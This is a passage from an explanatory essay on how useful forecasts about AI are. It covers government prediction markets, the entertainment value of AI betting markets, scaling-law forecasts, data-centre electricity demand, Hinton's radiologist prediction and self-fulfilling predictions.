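The closure might therefore mean that Coefficient Giving decided forecasting doesn't work, or that it wanted specialists in AI and other subjects to choose which forecasts to buy. One commenter welcomed the change because forecasting projects would presumably now have to compete with other ways of serving each fund's aims. Abramovitch was also pleased, but doubted that forecasting grants would fall below $5 million in 2026 or 2027.

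The closure still affects groups that make general forecasting tools. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, a small research group that has largely stopped work says that the FTX Future Fund and later Coefficient Giving took an interest in its field, but that both programmes "closed fairly quickly". Forecasting about AI has better prospects, because EA Funds is launching a Transformative AI Fund that will support forecasting alongside its main work on AI safety and governance.

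### Forecasting inside governments

The longest test of whether officials use forecasts comes from a prediction market that opened on the American intelligence agencies' classified network in 2010. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) tell its history in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*. Staff traded in points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts.

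The market seems to have been accurate. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 reports by professional analysts and posted the same questions on the market. The forecasts were in words, so other experienced analysts estimated the probabilities the words implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 0.114 closer to what happened. Some of this gap may come from errors in turning words into numbers, which would make the reports look less accurate than they were.

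Yet the agencies hardly used the market. One person interviewed by Samotin and colleagues estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited it, or at most one for every 9,500 forecasts. The National Intelligence Council took charge of the market for a time, then returned it to the research agency that had helped create it. That agency decided that running a permanent service was outside its mission, and the funding expired in 2020.

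In a second American programme, which ran from 2010 to 2015, the same research agency held a competition between teams that collected probabilities directly from forecasters. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, identified the first superforecasters and was more accurate than the classified market. The agencies circulated its training materials, but none of the 25 national security professionals whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to put forecasts of this kind into a finished report. The interviewees mostly blamed this on bureaucratic politics and a lack of interest in probabilities.

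This record suggests that accuracy alone doesn't lead people to use forecasts. It is weaker evidence about whether the forecasts would have helped, since officials can't benefit from information they never receive. A low number of citations also doesn't rule out private use, because an analyst might have checked the market before writing and not mentioned it.

The British government has had an internal forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar. About 200 regular forecasters used public information to answer the 30 to 40 questions open at any time. Their participation shows that officials were willing to forecast, but not whether ministers used the results.

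Public-health agencies came closer to using forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic. Metaculus ran a tournament to support decisions at the Virginia Department of Health, and Forbes reported that the government of El Paso, Texas, had found Metaculus' local predictions useful. Forecasters also sent predictions about vaccines and new variants to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though it isn't clear whether these changed any of the agency's decisions. Public-health agencies had an advantage over most AI policymakers because they made similar decisions repeatedly and could compare each forecast with the number of cases a few weeks later.

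### What a controlled trial would measure

A randomised trial could provide much better evidence than citations and testimony. The researcher from the Social Science Prediction Platform is planning one on how forecasts affect decisions in practice. The simplest design would give forecasts to a random half of the decision-makers and compare their results with those of the other half. The other half should receive something too, such as the average guess of three colleagues, because many organisations could use that instead.

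A trial like this can detect changed decisions fairly easily. Each person would write down a choice, then reconsider it after receiving either the forecast or the colleagues' guess. If 15% of people changed their minds after the forecast and 5% after the guess, the trial would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

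Better outcomes are much harder to detect, because most decisions would be the same with or without the forecast. Suppose a foundation often chooses between two projects, and half its choices succeed. Forecasts change one choice in ten, and raise the success rate of those choices from 50% to 70%. The overall success rate then rises only from 50% to 52%. Detecting that difference would take about 9,800 decisions made with forecasts and another 9,800 made without them.

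The foundation could save most of this effort by testing only the choices that change after staff see the forecast. For every decision, staff would record their choice before and after seeing it. Whenever the two differed, a coin toss would determine which one the foundation carried out. It would need about 180 changed choices, 90 in each group. If one choice in ten changed, that would take about 1,800 decisions instead of 19,600.

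Even 1,800 is a lot, and the result would apply most directly to small, repeated decisions such as grants. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers already do part of what this requires, because they often record probabilities for how their own grants will turn out. An AI company can't decide at random whether to release a dangerous model, and it won't make that decision thousands of times. But it can write down what it intends to do before it sees a forecast and again afterwards. If it later published both records, outsiders could see whether the forecast had changed the decision.

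## How much of AI prediction is entertainment?

The entertainment thesis is that people make and follow AI predictions mostly because they enjoy it or because it raises their standing with friends, much as many people follow football results without managing a team. Abramovitch relies partly on this thesis to argue against funding forecasting.

The strongest version of the view that AI prediction is entertainment accepts that predictions may be accurate and occasionally benefit someone. On this view, enjoyment determines which questions people ask and how soon those questions resolve. Hardly any decision depends on the answers, so better accuracy would add little. If this is right, most of the betting should be on exciting questions that resolve quickly. Most people who read the odds should have no decision to make, and surprising odds should rarely change what they do.

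### What people bet on

Prediction markets provide the best data because they record every trade. In a study for the magazine Asterisk (2026), Dan Schwarz examined all the markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest platforms, from January 2024 to early March 2026. He removed markets on subjects he considered never useful, such as sport, cryptocurrency prices and celebrities, which cut the total from about 194,000 to 13,500. He then used AI tools to pick out markets that might help people monitor risks, interpret news, anticipate policy, check leaders' claims or learn something new. That left 6,797, or 3.5% of the original total.

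Schwarz runs FutureSearch, the AI forecasting company whose tools sorted the markets, and he would gain if readers accepted his argument that chatbots will replace prediction markets as a source of forecasts. He also used his own judgement to decide which markets were useful. He removed weather markets, for instance, although a highway authority can save money by acting on a frost forecast. But even if all 13,500 markets left after his first cut were useful, they would be only 7% of the total.

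The money is just as concentrated. Schwarz reports that sport accounts for roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, and that sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of Polymarket's. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) puts sport's share of Kalshi's volume at 80%, but its figures start in July 2024, before Kalshi offered sports contracts. *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season* (Ramsey and Gouker, 2026) reports that Kalshi's volume approached $5 billion in one September weekend, and that 61% of it came from combination bets, which pay only if several things all happen.

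AI is a very small part of this trade. Schwarz found dozens of AI markets, with $25 million traded on which companies would have the top models on certain dates. The potentially useful markets on risks, news, policy and leaders' claims had about $6.6 billion in volume.

These totals exaggerate how much money people risk. Pew Research Center counts each contract at the $1 it pays if it wins, so someone who spends $1,000 on contracts at two cents each adds $50,000 to the volume. One contract was a bet that Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, would have the best AI model at the end of January 2026. The website Accrue lists the contract's volume as $7.5 million, about a quarter of that month's total for all companies, while the data site Struct lists $258,000 from 551 traders. The two figures would agree if Accrue counted possible payouts, Struct counted money spent, and the average price was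 about three cents.

Schwarz's $25 million is uncertain for similar reasons. According to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), Polymarket's "best AI" contracts had $36.3 million in trading volume in December 2025 alone. From August 2025 to February 2026, they had about $110 million. Even that total is less than 2% of the $6.6 billion.

### The "best AI" contracts

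Some of these contracts last only a week. On Robinhood's *Best AI this week* (2026), a contract that would pay $1 if Claude ranked first on 6 July cost 98 cents, and the equivalent contract for ChatGPT cost 2 cents. The result depended on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes on their answers. Schwarz objects that AI experts don't consider Arena a credible measure, because it uses votes instead of objective scores on tasks. He also thinks a week is too short to matter to anyone choosing a supplier or a regulation.

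A company buying a year's use of an AI system for its programmers needs to know how well each model does the company's own work, what each costs and whether the leader is likely to stay ahead. The 98-cent price indicates only which model Arena's voters will probably favour on Monday, and the company could see the current ranking for free. The price is no more useful to a legislature, because a law takes months to pass and its safety rules would normally apply to whichever company was in the lead.

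Which model is "best" also depends heavily on the measure. In late November, Google's models held the top three places on Arena's text leaderboard, while Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. According to DeFi Rate, Kalshi will check Arena at 10 a.m. for its December contract and Polymarket will check at noon, so the two platforms could name different winners if the lead changes in between. If companies are still tied after Polymarket's other tests, the one that comes first in the alphabet wins, which is a reasonable way to settle a bet but not to choose software.

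Other AI contracts are more relevant to real decisions. Kalshi offers one on which company will lead LiveBench's coding scores at the end of 2026. LiveBench's operators regularly rewrite the benchmark's questions so that models can't memorise the answers. In August, 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reported that traders were offering nearly 60 cents for Anthropic, while a panel of eight gave it a 35% chance and put OpenAI slightly ahead. A company choosing a coding tool could learn more from this contract than from the weekly one, because it concerns a result months away and depends on test scores.

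Anthropic's employees and future investors might use Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, which in early November gave a 65.5% chance of a value between $1.5 and $1.75 trillion. Its trading volume was about $319,000, compared with $4.2 million for October's "best AI" contracts. Interest in AI law seems to have been weaker still. In April, Struct listed a contract on whether the United States would enact an AI safety bill before 2027. The price implied a 27% chance, and the dollar amounts listed beside it were all $14,000 or less.

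### Who reads the odds

People who read the odds without betting could be evidence against the thesis, if they use what they learn. Paradigm (2026), an investment firm that favours prediction markets, commissioned a poll of about 1,000 likely US voters in February. It found that 19% browsed the odds for information without betting, 11% bet, and 6% did both.

Those figures are probably too high. Only 39% of the same voters had heard, seen or read anything about prediction markets in the past year, which is hard to reconcile with 36% using them. In April, *Americans Oppose Unfair Prediction Markets Usage, Even if Few Are Following It* (Harty and Cousens, 2026) reported that 14% of Americans said they used these markets.

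In another poll, reported in the American Institute for Boys and Men's *Most Americans see prediction markets as more like gambling than investing* (2026), half of prediction-market users gave entertainment as their main reason for using the markets, and 41% gave making money. Only 7% gave any other reason, so hardly any can have come mainly for information. The poll included just 96 users, so each of the larger figures could be off by about ten percentage points, and it may have missed people who see the odds only in the news. In Verasight's *Among prediction-market users, sports is the top thing they bet on* (2026), 57% of 145 users bet on sport and 17% on technology.

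It's much harder to find out what readers do next. Journalists often present AI odds as news in themselves. In October, *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reported to Taiwanese readers that Polymarket gave Google a 70% chance of having the month's best model. The article presented this as a sign of Google's strength in research and didn't mention that Arena's voters would decide the result. Google did win, but it's hard to think of a reader who could have used the forecast.

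24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) at least addresses people with a decision to make. It warns investors who are waiting for AI shares to fall that they are betting against the crowd. But it doesn't define a burst. An investor who plans to buy after a 20% fall can't use the 6% figure if the Polymarket contract requires a 50% fall.

### Fun, status and belonging

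Abramovitch compares the fun of forecasting to the fun of board games, which he plays without claiming to help the world. He thinks forecasters deceive themselves when they move the price on an AI question from 57% to 53% and feel they have improved public knowledge. In the cost-loss model, that correction matters only to people whose threshold for acting lies between 53% and 57%.

Forecasters can also gain status. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* announces the results of a forecasting contest that the blogger Scott Alexander ran with 2,975 participants. He recommends the winner's opinions on geopolitics to his readers and offers to publicise those who came second to fifth. In this contest status depends on accuracy, and readers learn whom to trust. When nobody scores predictions, a forecaster can gain more attention from a dramatic prediction than from a careful one, because few people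 will remember who gave a disaster a 3% chance if it never happens.

A prediction can also show which group someone belongs to. People who follow AI often ask one another for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will lead to catastrophe. They often don't specify what counts as doom or by when, so no one could check the answer or use it to decide how much to spend on protection. The answer is still a good sign of which side someone is on. Someone who says 90% probably wants to stop AI development, and someone who says 0.1% probably thinks the danger is hype.

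Murphy called a forecast consistent if it matches what the forecaster believes. Forecasts can become less consistent when they also signal which group someone belongs to. A person whose friends all say 20% may say 20% too, even if they think the chance is 2%. Group loyalty could be one reason experts and superforecasters barely moved towards each other during four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament, but people who sincerely interpret the evidence differently might not move much either.

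### Why poor accuracy doesn't end demand

In 1980 the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong proposed the "seer-sucker theory", which holds that people will keep paying seers however much evidence there is that no one can see the future. One of his examples was William Hamilton, a *Wall Street Journal* editor with a reputation for predicting the stock market. From 1902 to 1929 Hamilton forecast 90 changes in the market and was right about 45 of them. If people wanted predictions mainly to guide decisions, they would have good reason to drop forecasters with bad records.

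Armstrong suggested that some clients want forecasts as protection from blame. A manager who follows a famous expert can blame the expert if the plan fails. That forecast is useful to the manager and isn't entertainment, but the company that paid for it may get nothing from it.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected much more evidence for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He gathered more than 80,000 probability forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Simple rules that extended existing trends did better than the experts. The experts whom journalists consulted most often were less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. Tetlock thought this was partly because people with one big idea tell clear, confident stories, which make better television than a list of reasons for doubt. When their predictions failed, experts often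 said the event had almost happened or would still happen later.

Tetlock's result may not apply to AI forecasters. Cotra and the *AI 2027* team are well known, but they publish numbers and grade themselves, which the pundits rarely did. In the 2025 survey, enthusiasts predicted benchmark scores fairly well. Readers therefore have a reason to check a famous forecaster's record, but not to assume it's poor.

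### What the amusement can pay for

One reply to the entertainment thesis is that people who bet for fun pay for information that others can use. A well-informed trader can profit only if someone takes the other side of the bet. Casual bettors do this, and their losses reward other traders for doing research. They also provide liquidity, which lets people trade large amounts without moving the price much.

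Individuals seem to bear much of the cost. Gouker (2026), in *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?*, quotes preliminary findings from the New York City Council that individual accounts lost disproportionately compared with institutional ones, as did young people compared with older users.

Prediction markets may sometimes reward leaks instead of research. The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets* reports that bets on a single OpenAI release reached nearly $10 million, and that companies were struggling to stop employees from using confidential information to bet. An insider's bet can make a price more accurate, but it may only reveal a release date that the company was about to announce anyway.

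The evidence that more betting leads to better forecasts is mixed. Schwarz found that among markets lasting at least 90 days, about a quarter of his sample, those with more volume were more accurate. In shorter markets he found no statistically significant relationship, whether he measured accuracy 30 days or seven days before the end. He suggests that entertaining topics may attract less-informed traders, or that a few people may account for much of the volume. Even in the longer markets, the betting may not have caused the accuracy. A contract on whether Meituan, a delivery company, would have the best AI model had a large volume by one count, but almost anyone could have predicted that it wouldn't.

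The 2026 Iran war provides a stronger reply. Schwarz counts 2,821 markets that track risks, with $3.8 billion in volume. Of these, 199 cover armed conflicts day by day or week by week. During the war, traders' prices gave a continually updated estimate of how far the fighting would spread. When the Strait of Hormuz closed, the estimated chance of a US recession in 2026 rose from about 25% to 35%. News outlets quoted odds on the war, so people who never visited a betting site could use them.

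Schwarz considers shipping companies and energy traders the clearest beneficiaries, though he doesn't name any that changed their plans. The benefit is plausible because a shipping company must repeatedly decide whether a route is safe enough, and it knows what a detour costs.

These markets are better at following a known danger than at discovering a new one, because few people bet on a story until it is big. Kalshi's weekly questions about COVID-19 averaged only $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, traders gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level, and the cases passed it.

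Traders can do something similar for news about AI. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a contract tracking the company's likely value at its initial public offering fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then rose again after a day or two. A customer who feared that the government would destroy Anthropic could have found some reassurance in that.

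A hobby can also produce useful forecasts without any betting. Schwarz learned about COVID-19 from Metaculus in February 2020 and cancelled a trip that would have left him stranded. This is only one person's account of one trip, but it is an example of a forecast improving a decision, which forecasting organisations have found hard to publish evidence of.

### Has the betting spread to useful questions?

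Supporters of prediction markets hope that people who join for fun will go on to bet on serious subjects. Google's internal market in 2005 included entertaining questions for this reason, and Schwarz did the same when he set up its successor in 2020. If the plan were working on the public platforms, trading on useful questions would grow along with other trading.

| Trading volume | Earlier | Later |
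|---|---|---|
| Everything on Kalshi and Polymarket, per month | under $5bn (September 2025) | about $24bn (April 2026) |
| Potentially useful markets, per month | $534m (late 2024) | about $466m (early 2026) |
| Median useful market | $81,000 (late 2024) | $42,000 (early 2026) |
| Polymarket's "best AI" contracts, per month | $36.3m (December 2025) | $4.2m (October 2026) |
| Congressional elections, per election year | $379m (2024) | $1.87bn (2026) |

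Total trading rose almost fivefold in seven months. Over a longer period, useful trading fell by 13%, and the median useful market lost about half its volume. Schwarz also found that useful markets became more accurate until early 2025 but haven't improved since. He thinks bettors may need more time to move on to serious questions.

Sports trading has kept growing since his data ended. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi repeatedly broke its trading records during the football World Cup. Total prediction-market trading reached $19.46 billion in one week in September, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Volume Nears $20B as Polymarket US Takes Bigger Share* (2026). Trading in Polymarket's "best AI" contracts for the whole of October was about 1/4,600 of that amount.

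The fall in AI betting may partly reflect boredom. Anthropic won Polymarket's contract every month from February to September, and volume dropped from $22.5 million to $4.2 million. A company choosing an AI supplier would have needed information as much in September as in February, so the loss of interest in a predictable race fits the idea that people bet for entertainment. But volume didn't recover in October, when Google took the lead, so boredom can't be the whole explanation.

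Congressional elections are the best sign that betting is spreading to new subjects. The figures come from *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026), which also reports that volume on governors' races rose from $4 million in 2024 to $638 million in 2026. So bettors do move beyond presidential contests, though they had already traded more on the 2028 elections, almost all of it on the presidency, than on all the 2026 elections. Schwarz doesn't count election odds as useful, because polls already provide good estimates. He also doubts that anyone would act differently if the Democrats had a 45% chance of winning the Senate rather than a 41% chance.

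Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had expected large prediction markets on important events to revolutionise society. In January 2026 he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that such markets now existed but that he did not "feel revolutionized."

People who need the answer to a dull question could pay traders to work on it. A few thousand dollars of betting on an AI safety bill won't repay an expert for a week of research, but an insurer or a government department could add $50,000 for accurate traders to win. Such payments are rare, which Abramovitch takes as a sign that forecasts aren't very useful. They may also be rare because everyone can read a public price for free, so each organisation that would benefit can wait for another to pay.

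## What has followed when people acted on predictions about AI?

Betting volumes show which predictions interest people, but not which ones they rely on. AI developers, electricity companies and medical students have each had to decide how much to trust a prediction about AI, and some of the consequences are now visible.

### Scaling laws

Training a very large language model several times to find the best settings is too expensive, so developers train a series of small models, measure how they improve as computing power increases, and extend the trend to the large one. Researchers call the fitted trend a scaling law.

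They usually forecast the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. It describes the model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text. The formula in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is

L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the loss and C is the computing power used in training. The number c is a floor that no amount of computing power can get below. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as C grows.

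Suppose three small models use 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power and have losses of 3, 2.5 and 2.25. The second drop in loss is half the first. If each further tenfold increase in computing power halves the drop again, the remaining drops add up to 0.25, so the loss approaches 2. A model that uses a million units, 10,000 times as many as the largest of the three, should then have a loss of 2 + 0.25/2⁴, or about 2.016. OpenAI extrapolated about as far when it forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with up to 10,000 times less computing power, and its forecast was very close.

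OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. It left out the 15 hardest problems, divided the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. Most were accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss shortly after training began, so the forecast can't have determined whether to train the model, but it let the engineers check that the run had gone as planned. Meta used a scaling law earlier in the process, to decide how large to make Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained small models with up to 10²² arithmetic operations each and extrapolated to 3.8 × 10²⁵. The result suggested a model with 402 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and 16.55 trillion pieces of training text.

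Current forecasts of loss can be extremely accurate. Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a page about one model in the open research project Delphi, reports that the team registered a forecast for its largest model in advance. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and needed 300 times less computing power than the model itself. But accuracy depends heavily on the fitting method. *Meta Models* (2026) compared forecasts for Delphi's seven largest runs and found an average error of 0.018 for the team's own forecast and 0.149 for a standard curve.

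Developers have several advantages over people who forecast AGI. They learn within months whether their forecasts were right. They can fit a curve to dozens of small models and test it on medium-sized ones before paying for a large one. They also control the process they are forecasting, because they can use the same training method at every size. Someone forecasting AI's effect on employment can't keep employers' behaviour constant.

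Even so, developers can be too confident. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes research that found scaling estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they come from small models. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi write in *Conformalized Scaling Laws* that scaling laws guide decisions costing hundreds of millions of dollars. They found that the usual error ranges are too narrow when developers extrapolate far beyond their data.

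### What a scaling law leaves out

Developers want to know what a model will be able to do, and loss is an imperfect guide. Forecasting test scores directly is difficult because small models get almost every hard question wrong, and if they all score zero, there is no trend to extend. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a finding that only a minority of scaling laws for task performance extrapolate reliably.

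van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get information from models that would otherwise score zero. They made each question easier by revealing part of a worked solution, measured how scores rose with the amount of help, and used the pattern to estimate what a larger model would score with no help. Across several families of models and three tests, this reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3.

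One of their examples shows how an underestimate could do harm. Delphi's largest model solved 25.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, but a standard scaling law had predicted about 13%. If the test had measured a dangerous skill, the developer's safety team would have prepared for a model half as capable as the one it got. The harm from an overestimate is more obvious, because the developer may spend a fortune on a disappointing model.

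Developers now rely heavily on a later stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't reflect this stage. According to his figures, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 compared with 149.

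Researchers have begun fitting curves to reinforcement learning too. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses an S-shaped curve, in which performance rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. These forecasts don't yet reach far. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found them highly reliable in mathematics up to twice the computing power already used, and less so in coding and planning. By comparison, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with thousands of times less computing power.

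### Power for data centres

Electricity companies have a harder forecasting problem, because their forecasts depend on what other companies decide to build. They used to rely mainly on past growth in the economy and population. *Large loads and data centers*, by the energy consultancy E3, explains that these methods were never meant for data centres. Some electricity companies now calculate several possible paths for demand and the likelihood of each, while others count only projects with signed agreements.

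US utilities have raised their forecasts of growth in electricity demand very quickly. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) adds up how much they expected summer peak demand to grow over the following five years. The total was 24 gigawatts (GW) in 2022, 38 in 2023, 64 in 2024 and 166 in 2025. The 2025 total is 15 times New York City's peak demand, and data centres account for about 90 GW of it.

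Some of this demand will probably never appear. London Economics International (2025) found that developers have an incentive to request power for the same facility in several places and then build wherever they get the best terms. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey told Canary Media that a developer might approach five or more utilities about one project. Because new power stations and lines take years to build, utilities often include these requests in their plans as real demand, according to GlobeSt (2025).

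If a developer asks five utilities for 500 megawatts each to power a single data centre, and all five count the request in full, the national forecast rises by 2,500 megawatts instead of 500. The total would be right if each utility multiplied the request by its one-in-five chance of getting the project. But a utility can't easily work out that chance without knowing where else the developer has applied. Even 500 megawatts may be too high, since E3 notes that many data centres use far less electricity than they originally request.

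Some states have started asking for evidence that data center projects are serious. A Texas law requires developers to disclose requests elsewhere in the state and sets standards for showing a substantial financial commitment (Fortune, 2025). Catenaa's *‘Phantom’ Data Centers Skew US Power Forecasts* (2025) reports that removing speculative applications in Ohio cut projected power demand by 60%.

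Other forecasting methods also give lower totals. Slides published by NASEO, the association of US state energy officials, compare the utilities' forecast of 90 GW for data centres with two estimates of 60 to 65 GW, one of them based on shipments of computer chips. RMI, an energy research organisation, cites a bank's finding from May 2026 that more than 60% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2027 was not yet under construction. In January the largest US grid operator, PJM, cut its forecast of peak demand in summer 2027 from about 164 GW to 160 GW, according to Bloomberg's *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* (2026).

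Yet demand is growing. *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that average weekly peaks in Texas stayed above the 2023 record for six weeks from late July. The US Energy Information Administration expects national electricity use to rise by 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). The utilities' forecasts imply 32% growth in five years, or 5.7% a year. If the first two years go as the government expects, use would have to grow by about 8.3% in each of the next three to match the utilities' forecasts. That could happen if many large data centres open late in the decade. Growth averaged 8.5% a year in the 1950s, according to NASEO's slides, but it hasn't averaged more than 3% a year in any decade since 1980.

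### Who pays if the forecast is wrong?

Companies are already building power plants to meet the expected demand. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Texas was set to add nearly 28 GW of generating capacity, the largest part of it solar. It expected data-centre demand there to rise from 2.2 GW in 2025 to 4 GW in 2026 and possibly 8 GW by 2030. Most of the new capacity therefore can't be for data centres, and other customers could use some of it if the data centres aren't built.

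Where one company owns both the power stations and the network, London Economics International expects other customers to pay for any expansion that data centres turn out not to need. *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes an earlier case in which a public power system in Washington State planned five nuclear plants in the 1970s, partly because of a mistaken demand forecast, and completed only one. Some households in the region still pay for the unfinished plants in their monthly bills.

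A forecast can also raise customers' costs before anyone knows whether it is right. In PJM's region, power companies bid in auctions to have capacity ready in future years, and a higher demand forecast raises the price. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, says that higher forecasts pushed the total cost of this capacity from $2.2 billion in 2023 to $16.1 billion in 2025. The effect on household bills is less certain. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) describes a study that found only a small average increase in US counties after their first data centre opened, and says the question needs more research.

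Underestimating demand could be worse than paying for idle power stations. PJM's auction for 2028–29 secured 6.8 GW less than PJM's reliability standard requires (EconoTimes, 2026). *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* (Skinner, 2026) explains that grid operators may seek emergency authority to make data centres switch to their own generators if supplies run short this winter. That option makes a shortage caused by data centres less dangerous than one caused by millions of homes.

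The cost-loss rule shows why it matters who pays. Suppose a $2 billion power station would prevent a shortage that would cost $5 billion. The station is worth building if the chance of the shortage is above 40%. But if the utility can recover $1.8 billion from its customers and would bear the full cost of a shortage itself, it gains from building whenever the chance is above 4%, so it has little reason to question a high forecast.

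PPL's Pennsylvania utility expects data centres to more than triple its peak demand by 2030, and the head of PPL told analysts that the near-term risk of building too much generation "simply does not exist". PPL says that contracts back the projects in its forecast, often with commitments of tens of millions of dollars. Those commitments are a good reason to trust PPL's forecast more than one based on applications alone, but they may cover only a small part of what new power stations cost.

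### The advice to stop training radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers that nobody on stage disagreed. Gans separates Hinton's prediction about AI from his recommendation to stop training radiologists.

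Ten years later, radiologists are in great demand. Their average salary in the United States was $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has 400 radiology staff, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he thinks he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together.

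Hinton's recommendation to stop training radiologists could have been wrong even if his prediction about image analysis had been right. Suppose radiologists spend 60% of their time reading scans, and AI halves the time each scan takes. Each patient then needs 30% less of a radiologist's time. If the number of patients rises by 43%, hospitals need as many radiologists as before, and if it doubles, they need 40% more. To justify his recommendation, Hinton would also have needed to forecast how many scans doctors would order and how much of the work hospitals would hand over to AI.

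The possible errors also have very different consequences. If hospitals train radiologists and AI replaces them, some doctors will have spent years learning a skill nobody needs, though they can still use their general medical training. If hospitals stop training them and AI doesn't replace them, patients wait longer for results, and the shortage lasts for years because new radiologists take so long to train. Hinton's advice therefore needed much stronger evidence than a plausible trend in image recognition. Hospitals could have reduced training places gradually as AI took over actual work.

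It is much less clear how many students followed the advice. Marit Health, a company that publishes doctors' pay, claims that medical students "believed him and stopped applying". To test this, researchers would need to compare applications to radiology and other specialties before and after 2016, and ask students who chose something else whether AI was the reason. Surveys that ask only about worries can exaggerate the effect. In the 2026 poll of US college students, nearly half had thought at least a fair amount about changing their field because of AI, but that doesn't mean they all did. A doctor who wrote about Hinton in The New Republic was in college when Hinton spoke, and went into the profession anyway.

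### When a prediction changes the outcome

Marit Health goes further and says that Hinton's prediction caused the current shortage of radiologists. If so, it was what *Performative Prediction* (2023) calls a performative prediction, one that causally influences the thing it predicts. They can be self-fulfilling, like a rumour that a bank will fail, or self-defeating, like a traffic forecast that persuades drivers to avoid a busy road. Some people predict harm because they hope to prevent it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of doctors who estimate a patient's risk of an illness so that they can treat it early.

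The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this problem made accurate economic forecasting impossible, because a widely published forecast would change the economy it described. In 1954 other scholars, including Herbert Simon, showed that a forecaster could in principle allow for the reaction. Suppose a region has a 60% chance of a power shortage if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing a probability p leads companies to build more power stations, which reduces the chance to 0.6 − 0.5p. A forecast of 60% would then lower the true chance to 30%. The only accurate forecast solves

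p = 0.6 − 0.5p

which gives 40%. In practice the forecaster would rarely know how strongly people will react.

Accuracy isn't always a good guide to which predictions to publish. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasters can always find predictions that remain well calibrated after people react to them, but warns that these predictions may be undesirable. For example, investors might fund a new medical use of AI only if experts expect it to succeed. If experts publish a 90% chance of success, investors fund it and the chance is 90%. If they publish 10%, nobody invests and the chance is 10%. Both forecasts are accurate, but patients would be much better off with the first.

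Scaling laws may be the most important self-fulfilling prediction in AI, because they persuaded people to buy more computing power. The forecasts don't change the loss at a given amount of computing power. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) reports that two leading AI researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, give these laws as their reason for building enormously larger models. OODA Loop's *A new AI scaling law shell game?* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explaining that after seeing the scaling results "we're going to keep doing this".

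These statements are good evidence that the forecasts influenced major decisions, although founders may remember their reasons as tidier than they were. Any estimate of how much later today's AI would have arrived without the forecasts is conjecture. Developers might have noticed that larger models worked better and built them anyway, perhaps only a year or two later.

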